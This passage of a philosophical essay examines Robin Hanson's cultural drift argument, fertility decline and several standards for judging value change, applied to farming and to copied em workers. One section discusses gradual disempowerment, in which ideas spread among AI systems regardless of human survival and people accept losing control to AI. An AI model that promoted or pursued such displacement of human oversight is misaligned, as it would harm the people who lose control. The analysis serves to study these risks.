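He thinks this process has nearly stopped. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, whose elites now share a single world culture. The famines, plagues and wars that used to destroy cultures have almost ended as people have become healthier, richer and more peaceful. Norms also change faster because people treat activists as heroes, and activists mostly seek changes for reasons unrelated to survival. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so a custom that once worked may soon stop working.

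An example shows why the number of cultures matters. Suppose a hundred valleys of equal size each adopt a new marriage custom. In 60 of them, the custom shrinks the population by a third in every generation, and in the other 40 the population stays the same. After ten generations, only about 2.5 per cent of the people live under harmful customs. If instead all the valleys copy one fashionable city, and its custom is as likely to be harmful as any valley's was, there is a 60 per cent chance that everyone gets a harmful custom and no healthy valley is left to resettle the others.

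But if the city's people notice that their custom is emptying the valleys, they can change it without waiting for another culture to replace them. Science already allows some corrections of this kind. A country can learn the value of a vaccine from a trial, instead of dying of plague and leaving its land to neighbours who vaccinate. Low birth rates are harder to correct. Many rich countries have known about theirs for decades and have not managed to raise them for long.

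### Birth rates and the forecast

Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence. He thinks it is falling because the things that earn people status have drifted and now discourage large families. He predicts that world population will begin to fall and that innovation will stop in around 50 to 100 years. The descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, would then take hundreds of years to repopulate the earth and build a new civilisation.

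Half a million people who doubled their numbers every twenty years would pass eight billion after fourteen doublings, or 280 years. Hanson admits that projecting trends this far is naive, but he considers this outcome more likely than any other specific scenario.

Low birth rates are weaker evidence of changed values than they may seem. If Bostrom is right that people never cared much about reproductive success as such, contraception may have lowered birth rates without changing people's values. To show that values drifted, Hanson would need evidence that people today want fewer children than their great-grandparents would have wanted with the same income and contraceptives.

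The predicted end of innovation is also doubtful. Hanson relies on economic models in which the number of new ideas depends on the number of people. He cites a paper by the economist Charles Jones, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Jones says his results "are not a forecast". It also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, who think universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on population than it was when villagers improved their tools by trial and error. Boyd would worry about a population of 100,000, but he thinks ten billion is a lot. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

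Hanson accepts that machines could replace the missing researchers if human-level AI became cheap enough before the decline went too far. The essay reports that he doubted this would happen in time, and calls his doubt quite pessimistic given the progress AI had recently made. AI has advanced much further since then, which makes this the weakest part of his forecast. AI progress is a weaker answer to his worry about values, because a society can keep inventing things while its norms drift.

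### Whose loss it would be

In a 2024 talk, Hanson said he was scared because cultural evolution is humanity's "main engine". *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view its failure would be bad. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection has worked as it does in a healthy evolutionary system. Hanson urges his audience to look at their culture from the outside, but the losses he lists, such as centuries with little innovation and a less liberal world, matter only to someone who already values innovation and liberalism.

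Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that a very different culture would not keep. He wrote that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall and its replacement by Christian culture. The outside view is useful because it lets people see the threat.

This reply is sensible, but it puts Hanson on the other side of the original dispute. If Romans should have resisted the Christians, then weavers who loved their evenings should have resisted the households that worked late, and people today may resist the em economy. Yet Hanson had asked critics of that economy to try to sympathise with descendants who reject their values. Modern people who prefer one child to six have also rejected their ancestors' values, but in a post that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, he says he feels betrayed by his culture and can no longer stay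 loyal to its key norms and status markers.

Hanson could reconcile these attitudes by holding that descendants' values deserve acceptance only when selection has kept them adaptive. He would then need to defend adaptiveness as a standard for judging values. The precedent argument does not support that standard, because Hanson himself attributes the changes people most readily approve of, such as the spread of equal rights for women, mainly to wealth. The symmetry argument doesn't support it either, since it gives no special authority to values that selection produced.

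Or he could treat adaptiveness only as a means, as "Neo Social Darwinism" partly does, because people can't keep what they care about for long if their culture dies. When one reader wanted to hold on to freedom and tolerance even if they were not the most adaptive values, Hanson asked how far into the future the reader's values extended, since cultures that are not adaptive do not last. The reader answered that lasting for a while with good values would be better than lasting longer with bad ones. Someone who wants survival only for the sake of freedom and tolerance can consistently give that answer.

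*Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests that Hanson's reasoning may be circular. He wants to save some parts of modern culture from selection, but the wish to resist selection is what has put the culture in danger. The problem is better described as a trade-off. If a town can survive with two free evenings a week but not with seven, people who love free evenings have good reason to give up five. If it can survive only with none, its survival no longer preserves the free evenings they love. The town needs some standard other than adaptiveness to judge which sacrifices are worthwhile.

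Hanson had asked readers not to privilege present values over later ones, but he now wants to change present values on purpose, which would go further than trading some values for others. In October 2026, he warned that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. *The End of Culture* (2026) recommends steering culture deliberately, which would require people to learn how to manage cultures, build governments that can achieve the goals they set, and value adaptation more. Hanson thinks the last step is the hardest. Since few people care about their group's adaptive success, he suggests that they might instead aim to have a million people living in space by an early date, a goal that a collapse would delay.

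### What "maladaptive" means for a value

A value can spread because its holders have many children or because they win over other people's children. Modern city dwellers have few children, but their way of life spreads very well because migrants keep choosing it. Medieval cities often had more deaths than births, yet they lasted for centuries because newcomers arrived from the countryside. Whether their way of life was adaptive depends on whether one counts births or recruits, as it does for a childless music teacher with 300 pupils.

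Hanson answers that people are biological, and a lineage without adaptive behaviour soon ends. This argument is inadequate for a city that can recruit outsiders, but it is stronger for a culture that covers the whole world. Once every village has adopted the city's habits, the city has no countryside left to recruit from.

Groups like the Amish might then replace the liberal culture, but Hanson's projection requires most of their children to stay. Readers of *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* suggest instead that such groups will change as they grow, and that liberal branches will split off. That has happened before. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by some counts a tenth of Americans descend from the Mayflower Puritans, who were once an insular group with large families. If enough children leave, the fertile groups will keep adding people to the liberal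 culture instead of replacing it. Hanson could still be right that the adjustment would be harsh, because the fall of a global culture would harm almost everyone.

People could measure adaptiveness perfectly and still not know which changes to welcome. In *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count release from surplus moral constraints as an important type of moral progress, at least for anyone who values liberty. For example, a weaver may feel guilty about singing on a Sunday long after the town council has dropped its ban. If her daughter doesn't feel that guilt, she is freer and nobody is worse off, whether or not the change helps the town survive.

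Strong selection also has a poor moral record, as the long history of slavery shows. When selection weakened, people became freer to drop cruel norms as well as useful ones. Weak selection doesn't favour better norms either, so improvement has to come from something else, such as argument or sympathy. Hanson's account is a good reason to check how unselected changes affect a society, but not to presume that they make its values worse.

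### Selection among AI systems

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is a bit more optimistic that cultural drift can be stopped, provided that ems (emulated human brains) or broadly human-level AI arrive before the present civilisation falls. Most people refuse to let markets run much more of human life, but they seem readier to let markets run the world of AI. He thinks capitalism could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift.

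Hanson names two obstacles. People might love AIs so much that they protect them from markets, as they protect humans. Or people might fear AIs so much that they pass laws tying AI to human culture. Hanson objects to such laws because they would keep AI values close to human ones. One of his readers asked why anyone should want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. If adaptiveness is the standard, there is nothing wrong with successors who do this.

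Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, explains how such a culture could arise in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026). In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. An epidemic was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Kulveit knows of nobody who believes the prophecy today, because it ruined the community that believed it.

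He takes this as a limit on how harmful a culture can become. A germ or an idea that kills its hosts too quickly has trouble spreading. But the limit disappears when a germ spreads mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, because the second species can die without slowing it down. Until now, every idea has needed human brains. If ideas come to spread and change mainly among AI systems, human survival will no longer affect which of them succeed.

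Kulveit's first example of the new process is harmless. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an eleven-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. In future, Kulveit expects ideas that are subtler than those that lead to mass suicide and that persuade people to pour their resources into spreading them through AI.

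The Xhosa case supports him less than it first appears to. More than nine million Xhosa are alive today, as a reader pointed out. The belief disappeared even though the people survived. The survivors had seen the prophecy fail, and learning from the disaster may have ended the belief as much as death did. People could also learn from the failures of AI-made ideas. If an idea can spread without humans, harming them wouldn't help it spread. It could still harm them as a side effect if its spread took up land, energy or money that they needed.

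The comments under *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* quote a more general objection by the researcher Tom Davidson. He argues that people have strong survival instincts, and he expects them to own huge wealth. They would prefer to deal with AI systems that are good for them, so even ideas that AI systems exchange among themselves would lose influence if people could see that those ideas were harmful. One reply is that money does not protect anyone from ideas, because culture helps to set the goals that people spend it on. It cites MacAskill, who persuaded many people to give away money and change careers without any superhuman powers of persuasion.

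Davidson's safeguard is like the coffee drinkers' power to reject poisoned coffee, which works as long as they can detect the poison and still mind being poisoned. Kulveit expects that losing control to AI will probably feel fine, because people will have acquired a culture that justifies it and counts it as moral progress.

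## Choosing the standard by which to judge

Kulveit expects people to see the loss of control to AI as moral progress. Their approval would be decisive under some standards and count for little under others. The shift from foraging to farming shows how much judgments under five such standards can differ. In the table, "present" values are those people hold when the change begins, which here means the foragers' values.

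| Standard | Question about farming | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Present values as they are | Did the result suit what foragers cared about? | A loss |
| Present values after reflection | Would foragers have approved if they had known more and thought it over? | Probably a loss at first, unclear in the long run |
| The descendants' own values | Did farmers approve? | A gain |
| The welfare of everyone who lives | How well did people's lives go? | Depends on how much numbers count |
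| The way the change came about | Could people assess the change, refuse it and go back? | Acceptable for the first farmers, not for many later ones |

### Present values as they are

On this standard, a change is a loss if it makes the future worse by the values people already hold. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Value Deathism* that it doesn't matter whether later people will mind the change. Hanson had written that it is "ok (if not ideal)" if descendants' values deviate from ours, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had said that human values would keep evolving. Nesov compares this attitude to the way people persuade themselves that death is an illusion or even a good thing because it seems unavoidable. He thinks the difficulty of preventing a change has no bearing on whether it is a loss.

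One of his readers points out that you would not accept $1,000 a year for life on condition that someone tortured your family a minute after your death. You wouldn't be there to mind, but you care about what happens to your family, not just about how you will feel. You would probably still refuse if the torturer promised to drug them so that they approved afterwards. Similarly, a forager may care that nobody in her valley has to kneel to anyone else, and she doesn't get what she wanted if her great-grandson kneels gladly.

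Another reader objects that what is possible affects what people ought to want. Someone whose highest aim is to square the circle should give it up on learning that it can't be done. Impossibility is a good reason to stop trying, but a doctor who stops treating a dying patient can still think the death is bad.

People's present values can also include a desire for change. One reader wants future decisions to be made by people who have seen the future and reflected on it, whether or not he is among them. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* describes a similar view from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who thinks human values have always involved change from one generation to the next. People who want this would regret a future that never departed from their own opinions. But they can want informed change without wanting changes that happen because the people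 who disagreed went bankrupt.

The best argument for this standard is that people can only care about the future with the values they have. Its main weakness is that it preserves their mistakes, as it would have preserved those of the Briton of 1720. It is also unclear whose values count as "ours". One of Nesov's readers distinguishes the values of modern, educated Westerners from a core that all civilisations have shared, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Most historical changes look like losses by the first set, but far fewer do by the second. Farmers still loved their children, for example, but farming was a loss by the foragers' full set of values because foragers resented rulers.

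### Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

Present values may also appeal to people partly because they are familiar. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60 per cent preferred what they had, and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58 per cent preferred their existing service and 6 per cent chose the more reliable one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites this as evidence of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are.

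Bostrom and Ord's "The Reversal Test" proposes a test for anything that can vary by degrees. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase human intelligence, we ask her whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels can have that property, so she needs to explain why the present one does. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

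Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably made the heart about the right size for the body. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes and doorways. The possible losses from a change may also outweigh the possible gains, or the change may benefit only people who don't yet exist.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to allow for such replies. Suppose a poison in the water is about to dull everyone's mind, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset it. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the poison clears, and everyone will become cleverer unless they deliberately damage their brains. Doing that would be absurd. Anyone who agrees is accepting higher intelligence, with whatever risks and drawbacks it brings, and so has a strong reason to accept the therapy even if there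 had never been a poison.

Both tests work less well on values. Suppose a weaver cares equally about music and cloth, and scores a town by multiplying the share of its time spent on music by the share spent on cloth. If the townspeople share her values, they divide their time equally and score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they care a little more or a little less about music, they divide it 60–40 and score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By her values, the present level of concern for music is therefore the best, and she can explain why. But a weaver who gave music more weight could say the same about a different level. Each can answer the reversal test without giving anyone else a reason to agree with her.

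The test is more useful against someone who claims that her values are correct, or that they are the ones she would hold after reflection. For that to be true, she would have to care about music to exactly the right degree already, which would be a coincidence.

The double test also depends on when people answer. Suppose a fever makes the townspeople care less about singing, and they open a choir school that restores their old level of interest. When the fever passes, they will care more about singing than they ever did, unless they close the school. They have to decide whether to close it before the fever passes, because afterwards their values will have changed.

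Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test gives a less definite answer when the change is large, and they mostly set aside the possibility that a result is worse because of how it came about. Both limits apply to farming, which changed nearly everything and often spread by replacing people. The test also doesn't count against a forager who wants even less bossing than her band already has, because she isn't claiming the present level is best.

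### Present values after reflection

People can correct their values without letting their descendants decide which values are better. Bostrom takes this approach when he asks whether we would "upon reflection" favour a world in which alien forms of organisation have replaced human minds. His standard is reflective endorsement, which means judging a change by what people would approve of if they had fuller information and thought carefully. A forager might fear ploughing because she thinks it angers the spirits, and also dislike it because it leads to kings. With better information, she could stop fearing it but still dislike it.

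Her verdict would depend on how much of the future she learned about. She would probably refuse to farm if she heard only about the next few thousand years, with their malnutrition, forced labour and kings, but she might hesitate to refuse if she also heard about vaccines and the abolition of slavery.

The weakness of this standard is that reflection may have no single result. A forager who thinks first about hungry children and then about kings may reach a different conclusion from one who thinks about them in the opposite order. Someone also has to decide which ways of thinking are mistakes. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses a man who could raise his monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200 but refuses because he cares very little about his retired self. A corrected version of him would pay more only if caring so little is irrational.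 Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always go by the person's own view of what is rational.

Farming raises the same problem, because farmers have to save seed and wait for the harvest. A forager who cares much more about this week than about next winter may be making a mistake, or she may value the present more.

### The descendants' own values

The best reason to judge a change by the values of the people who live after it is that they know what the new life is like and have to live it. Farmers in many parts of the world thought kings were natural and right, so by their values the shift to farming was a gain.

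But the change also produced the values by which they judged it. A similar problem affects a test that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein devised for "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as listing the healthy food first on a menu. They consider a nudge legitimate if the people it influenced would think afterwards that it had made them better off. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that the test goes wrong when the nudge changes people's values. In Pettigrew's example, a man prefers not to have children, but the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but he would also have been glad if the government had left him alone.

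Any process that makes people satisfied with its results passes this test, however bad the results are. The weavers' descendants, for example, would have been glad whichever side had won. Since every outcome of such a process passes, the test can't help anyone choose among them.

The philosopher Jon Elster examined a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that people have unknowingly fitted their wants to what they can get. Hanson would use the word for preferences that help people survive. If the Greek woman whom Morris saw under her sack had said that she liked walking, she might have been in the fox's position. Elster contrasted this with learning. If her husband bought a second donkey and she soon preferred to ride, her liking for walking was probably adapted.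 She would be more likely to keep walking if she had discovered real pleasures in it.

Adapted preferences are not always suspect. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) considers a former lawyer with dementia who once loved art galleries and foreign cities and now likes colouring pictures and dancing to a stereo. With fewer options, she may pay closer attention to each and find pleasures she was once too busy to notice. Pettigrew is more worried about preferences formed under oppression. Subjects in farming societies may have had both kinds of preference. For example, they may have enjoyed the seasons because they paid attention to them, and revered the king because they had no choice.

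Selection can also leave contented survivors, as in the weavers' town. If the foxes that want grapes starve, the remaining foxes haven't adapted their preferences, and they won't start eating grapes if someone lowers the vine. Elster's criticism doesn't apply to them, so anyone who objects to the change needs another reason, such as what happened to the foxes that starved.

### The welfare of everyone who lives

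The farmers whose approval we know about are mostly those who did well out of farming. The best feature of a standard based on welfare is that it also counts the slaves, the wives and the foragers who lost their land, even if no record of their opinions survives. It also lets us compare the lives of people who disagree about almost everything, because hunger and pain make life worse for foragers and farmers alike.

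Judging by welfare is difficult when population size changes, because total and average welfare can move in opposite directions. Suppose a valley can support 50 foragers with a welfare of 8 each, or 1,000 farmers with a welfare of 1 each. Switching to farming raises the total from 400 to 1,000 but lowers the average from 8 to 1. Judged by the total, farming is an improvement as long as each farmer's welfare is above 0.4, but judged by the average it is a severe loss. If the calculation also includes everyone who has lived since industry began, farming may have raised both the total and the average, because today's long and comfortable lives depend on it.

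People also have to agree on what makes a life go well. If welfare means getting what one wants, a person who stops wanting something they can't have loses nothing. If it means having certain good things, such as friendship and freedom, someone has to decide which things count, and a forager and a king would disagree about that.

### How the change came about

We may be able to judge a change in values by how it happened, without first choosing between the old values and the new ones. Nora Ammann (2023) begins a series on value change by arguing in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable. In the next part, she argues that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not. Daniel, for example, is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he listens to it for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz, and the cult uses drugs and psychological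 pressure until she loves jazz too. Both end up with the same new value, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa.

Ammann thinks the difference lies mainly in how much each person directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Her examples suggest three tests.

- **Reasons.** People should be able to assess the reasons for the change. They can't understand all of them in advance, since Daniel can't know what loving jazz is like until he does. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "proleptic" for reasons like his, which rest on an early and incomplete grasp of something good. What matters is that he can learn more as he listens and act on what he learns.
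- **Freedom from coercion.** Nobody should force or manipulate people into the change. There are doubtful cases, such as Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a video platform keeps recommending it. The platform doesn't drug anyone, but its owner profits from compulsive viewing and may make it harder for him to stop and think.
- **Reversibility.** People should be able to stop or go back. Daniel can stop going to concerts at any time, while Elsa may no longer be able to want to leave.

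The great strength of this standard is that it explains what is wrong in Elsa's case without implying that anything is wrong with jazz. But a good process can have a bad result. A band of foragers might talk freely for a month and decide to enslave its neighbours. The neighbours' lack of freedom would be a fault in what the band did, not in how its members' values changed.

A bad process can also have a good result. Ammann accepts that her standard would normally forbid someone to press a button that magically made everyone peaceful. One of her readers compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might sensibly commit to such a change, knowing that she couldn't turn back. Ammann sees the appeal but is wary of relying on what an idealised future self would approve, because there may be several such selves and nobody knows what they would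 say. Requiring legitimacy means missing some opportunities, but she thinks giving it up would risk much worse outcomes. Her standard doesn't always favour caution, either. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

The first people to plant seeds beside their camp could compare farming with foraging and go back if they disliked farming. Their great-grandchildren often couldn't go back. If 1,000 people lived in a valley that could support only 50 foragers, 950 would have to leave or starve before the rest could return to foraging. Where farmers took over foragers' land, the foragers had even less choice. The same change can therefore be legitimate for the people who start it and illegitimate for most of those who come later.

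### Whether competition can pass

Some competition passes all three tests easily. If two choirs compete for singers, people can attend both, join the one they prefer and switch back the next year. One way of singing may disappear over time, but only because people who knew both kept choosing the other.

The weavers' case is harder to judge. The late-working household threatened nobody and only offered cheaper cloth, which most people wouldn't call coercion. But it left the early closers unable to keep both their evenings and their looms. If an early closer starts working late to avoid ruin and later finds that she likes it, she still made the change under pressure, and by then a rival may have taken the customers she would need to go back to closing early.

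Competition is more likely to be legitimate if people who lose can still make a living. A guild could help by lending a loom and a year's income to any weaver who wanted to try closing at dusk again. Weavers could then compare the two lives, and we could learn something about the value of an evening from their choices. However, the guild would have to charge its members for this, so a town without a guild could sell cheaper cloth. Competition can therefore undermine the conditions that would make it legitimate, unless the same rules cover all competitors.

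It also matters who has the power to change people's values. Pettigrew objects to governments nudging people towards ends they have not settled on and might not have chosen. He compares this to party propaganda in schools, and extends the worry to anyone with great power over people's lives. No one in a market of hundreds of small workshops has that much power, but a single large employer might.

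When competition works by displacement, there is no change of mind to examine, so tests of how someone came to love jazz don't apply. We would have to ask instead whether the early closers had a fair chance to live by their values and pass them on. Someone who sells her looms at a good price and joins friends in an early-closing town has had a better chance than someone who goes hungry.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

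Requiring approval both before and after a change doesn't always solve the problem of self-approval. In a case Pettigrew gives, a man slightly prefers having a child to remaining childless, but parenthood will make him value his whole life much less. He will still prefer life with the child to life without it, so he approves both before and after, although he would have been better off without children.

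Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a group of selves who live at different times. The present self makes decisions for the whole group, much as the head of a university department decides on behalf of colleagues who will later take over the job. For each possible future, the present self should take a weighted average of how highly the selves in that future value it:

V = a × P + (1 − a) × F

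Here P is how highly the present self values that future, F is how highly the self living in that future would value it, and a is the weight the present self gives its own view. In Pettigrew's examples, a is 3/4.

| Man deciding whether to adopt | Future | P | F | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would be unhappy as a parent | Adopts | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| | Remains childless | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Would be happy as a parent | Adopts | 8 | 128 | 38 |
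| | Remains childless | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The method compares how highly each future self would value the life he actually gets, so it isn't enough for a future self to prefer his life to the alternative. The first man should therefore remain childless, even though he would approve of adopting at both times, and the second should adopt, even though he doesn't want to now.

The second man should adopt unless he gives his present self at least 97 per cent of the weight. Almost any weighting can therefore still favour a process that makes people enthusiastic enough about its results. Pettigrew lets the present self ignore another self whose values it finds morally abhorrent, which would rule out the worst cases. But then present values again determine which later values count.

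Past selves can also have a claim. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short account of the proposal, suggests that we may owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices put us where we are. A reader's summary of *What We Owe the Past* gives three reasons to respect the values of the dead: they may have been right, our actions can affect how well their wishes are fulfilled, and our example may encourage later people to respect our wishes. The reader thinks many of the essay's arguments are flawed, and the first reason would apply equally to the living, who might also be right. But a farmer whose ancestors drained the marsh might reasonably feel that she owes them something.

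Applying the method across generations raises further problems. Pettigrew gives a person's other selves some weight because they belong to the same person, but a forager's descendants are other people. She needs a different reason to count their values, such as the effect her choice will have on their lives.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone, but she will have a different child. Like Wallace's young mother, she will be glad of whichever child she has. Pettigrew thinks she should wait. Her choice also determines who her future selves will be, and they would be equally happy with either choice, so her present preference decides it.

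His calculation includes only Deborah's selves, not the child's. A child born with the risk couldn't say that waiting would have been better for him, because if Deborah had waited, he would never have existed. Most farmers likewise can't complain that the ancestors who took up farming deprived them of a better life as foragers, since other people would have lived that life. The foragers may still have chosen badly. But a standard that counts only harm to particular people gives little basis for judging their choice, so the case against farming has to rest on the foragers' own losses, or on the view that a future with better lives is better whoever lives them.

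The two futures also contain different numbers of people. Pettigrew's weights always add up to 1. He thinks this is reasonable when each future contains the same number of selves, but possibly implausible otherwise. If the farmers' combined weight is fixed, 1,000 of them count no more than one would. If each person has equal weight instead, 1,000 farmers count twenty times as much as 50 foragers. The method would then tend to favour whichever values left the most people to hold them, as long as those people were reasonably satisfied, and this would come close to making fitness the standard again.

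### Which standards can be combined

Several of the standards work better together than alone. We can use how a change came about to judge how much to trust the descendants' approval. As with the weavers, their approval counts for more if they have tried both lives and were free to choose, and for very little if they grew up under a king who killed doubters. We can also treat their approval as information instead of a verdict. A forager deciding whether to farm would want to hear from people who had done it, just as someone thinking of adopting a child would want to talk to parents.

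Reflective endorsement is the best standard for combining this information. Anyone choosing among the standards has to use her current values, so it makes sense to correct those values as far as possible first. She can then consider everyone's welfare, including that of people who lost out, and whether they had any choice. She might, for example, rule out any future in which people's lives aren't worth living, then compare the rest. Reflection doesn't determine how much weight to give each consideration, but it lets her notice when she is relying on a factual mistake or ignoring someone.

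Making the descendants' approval decisive is harder to combine with other standards. If they approve of what happened, neither the judge's own reflection nor questions about force can affect her verdict. She can still use those standards if she gives the descendants' approval only some weight.

Some disagreements would survive any amount of reflection. Suppose that, after reflecting, a forager still thinks nobody should rule anyone else, while a farmer still thinks a good king should rule everyone. If there is enough land, they can live in separate valleys. If they share a valley, they can limit the king's powers or choose him by vote, but no arrangement will give both what they want. Weighting their views may produce a decision, but that decision gives the loser no reason to think she was wrong.

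Welfare and process can also conflict in ways no compromise resolves. Suppose farmers seize a valley by force, and their descendants live there happily for a thousand years. Enough good lives will eventually outweigh the seizure if force is only a harm to be weighed against the benefits, but not if taking land by force is wrong whatever the benefits. A judge can say that the valley is now a good place to live and that the farmers should never have taken it, but she would still have to choose between the two standards if another group of farmers asked whether to take the next valley.

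## Applying the standards to minds copied for their productivity

The farmers and foragers existed before anyone asked what they wanted, but in an em economy employers decide which minds will exist. A firm that needs contracts drafted can copy the lawyer who most enjoys drafting them, and may be able to alter the copy so that she enjoys nothing else.

### The 2016 exchange

Alexander's review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex arranges possible futures along a spectrum. It runs from the present world, through ems with leisure and then ems without it, to an economy of machines trading with machines, in which nobody benefits. Alexander thinks small changes to em minds would push the economy towards that end. Hanson suggests that ems may suppress their sexual desires to save time, and Alexander expects this to happen almost as soon as the em era begins. He adds a stimulant that acts only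 on chosen parts of the brain, so that workers can't daydream on the job. He also expects wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. If an employer controlled the stimulation, a worker might never want to think about anything except her present task. Alexander sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such ems and one that runs entirely on algorithms. He grants that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but says he would make any sacrifice to defend them.

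In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says Alexander undervalues what human traits do. These traits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and reusing them makes more sense than throwing them out. A wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who think only about the task often lose out to those who also tend their relationships with colleagues. Hanson's best example is Alexander himself, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. Many copies of him, pretty much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy, and people already admire workaholics like him.

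### Three minds at the same desk

Alexander and Hanson often picture different kinds of minds. Suppose a firm wants to copy the contract lawyer who agrees to work for a subsistence wage. It could copy her much as she is, producing a devoted worker who puts in twelve hours a day, takes pride in a well-drafted clause, jokes with her team and sometimes wishes for a free afternoon. Or it could first remove every desire that doesn't help her draft contracts, producing an altered worker who is conscious and content but never wishes for a free afternoon. Or it could use an unconscious system that drafts the same contracts. The altered worker belongs in Bostrom's world of all work and no fun, and the unconscious system in his economy of mindless modules.

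The table judges three economies, each with one of these doing most of the work, against an economy like today's.

| Standard | Devoted worker | Altered worker | Unconscious system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values as they are | Some loss, mainly of leisure | A severe loss | A total loss unless conscious owners remain |
| Present values after reflection | Acceptable if she agreed to the copying and likes her life | Probably a loss | A useful tool if conscious owners remain, otherwise a total loss |
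| The descendants' own values | A gain | A gain | No verdict, because the system neither approves nor objects |
| The welfare of everyone who lives | A gain if her life is good and numbers count | Depends on whether contentment is enough for a good life | Depends on the owners, because the system has no welfare |
| The way the change came about | Acceptable if people could refuse and still make a living | Fails if she could not refuse the alteration or undo it | Depends on what happened to the people it replaced |

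### Where the standards disagree

The standards differ most on the altered worker. She approves of her life, but the engineers who removed her other desires also removed her reasons to complain, so we can learn very little from her approval.

Ems would allow a better test than history does. According to Hanson, they could afford to store a copy of themselves every few minutes and would keep recordings of their lives. The firm could restart the lawyer from a copy made before the alteration, show her what her altered self does all day, and ask whether she wants that. Hanson also describes a "safe" that two copies can enter but that lets out only a yes or no. One copy could learn everything about the altered life, and the answer would tell the lawyer what she would conclude with that information, which comes close to reflective endorsement in practice.

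But the firm can choose whom to ask. If it tests a thousand lawyers and one says yes, it can give every job to copies of her. Each copy comes from someone who sincerely agreed, while the 999 who refused lose their work. Even if the test shows that the alteration is right for her, it can't show that a profession made up of her copies is better than the one it replaced.

The welfare standard gives no single answer about the altered worker. Unlike the devoted worker, who wants an afternoon she can't have, the altered worker has no unmet wishes, but she has no friendships either. Alexander doubts that contentment is enough, and compares the em world to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a comfortable, contented society that most readers would hate to join.

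Even the devoted worker's leisure is hard to assess. Alexander imagines an em who spends every day on holiday. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully. Yet of every 1,001 days these ems live, 1,000 are working days. The copies have done well if we judge their lives by what they remember, but they have almost no leisure if we count hours. Hanson expects most ems to be short-lived copies like these, and thinks they would regard their ending as forgetting a day rather than dying.

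The example also weakens one of Hanson's replies. He says the need for breaks is deeply entrenched in how people work well, and that the benefit of a break doesn't depend much on motivation. That may be true, but a copy made at the end of a break already has the benefit, so competition could preserve the need for rest even if hardly anyone rests.

How to judge the unconscious system depends on who owns it. In *Ascended Economy*, a follow-up to his review, Alexander imagines a steel company that sells only to a maker of mining robots, which sells only to the steel company. The two could fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wants. But he concludes that such a loop could form only by accident. The first companies sold to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, so human customers and shareholders should remain at the end of every chain. He still worries that in a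 chain of a hundred companies, each may serve the next slightly badly, until the last one's work has little to do with what any person wants.

### Which mind competition would produce

Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity, because brains are too complex for engineers to redesign. He told the journalist Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that ems would inherit mostly the same range of desires as humans, including desires that no longer serve a purpose. But he expects some inclinations to weaken, such as those for art, sex and parenting, which would make the devoted worker slightly more like the altered one.

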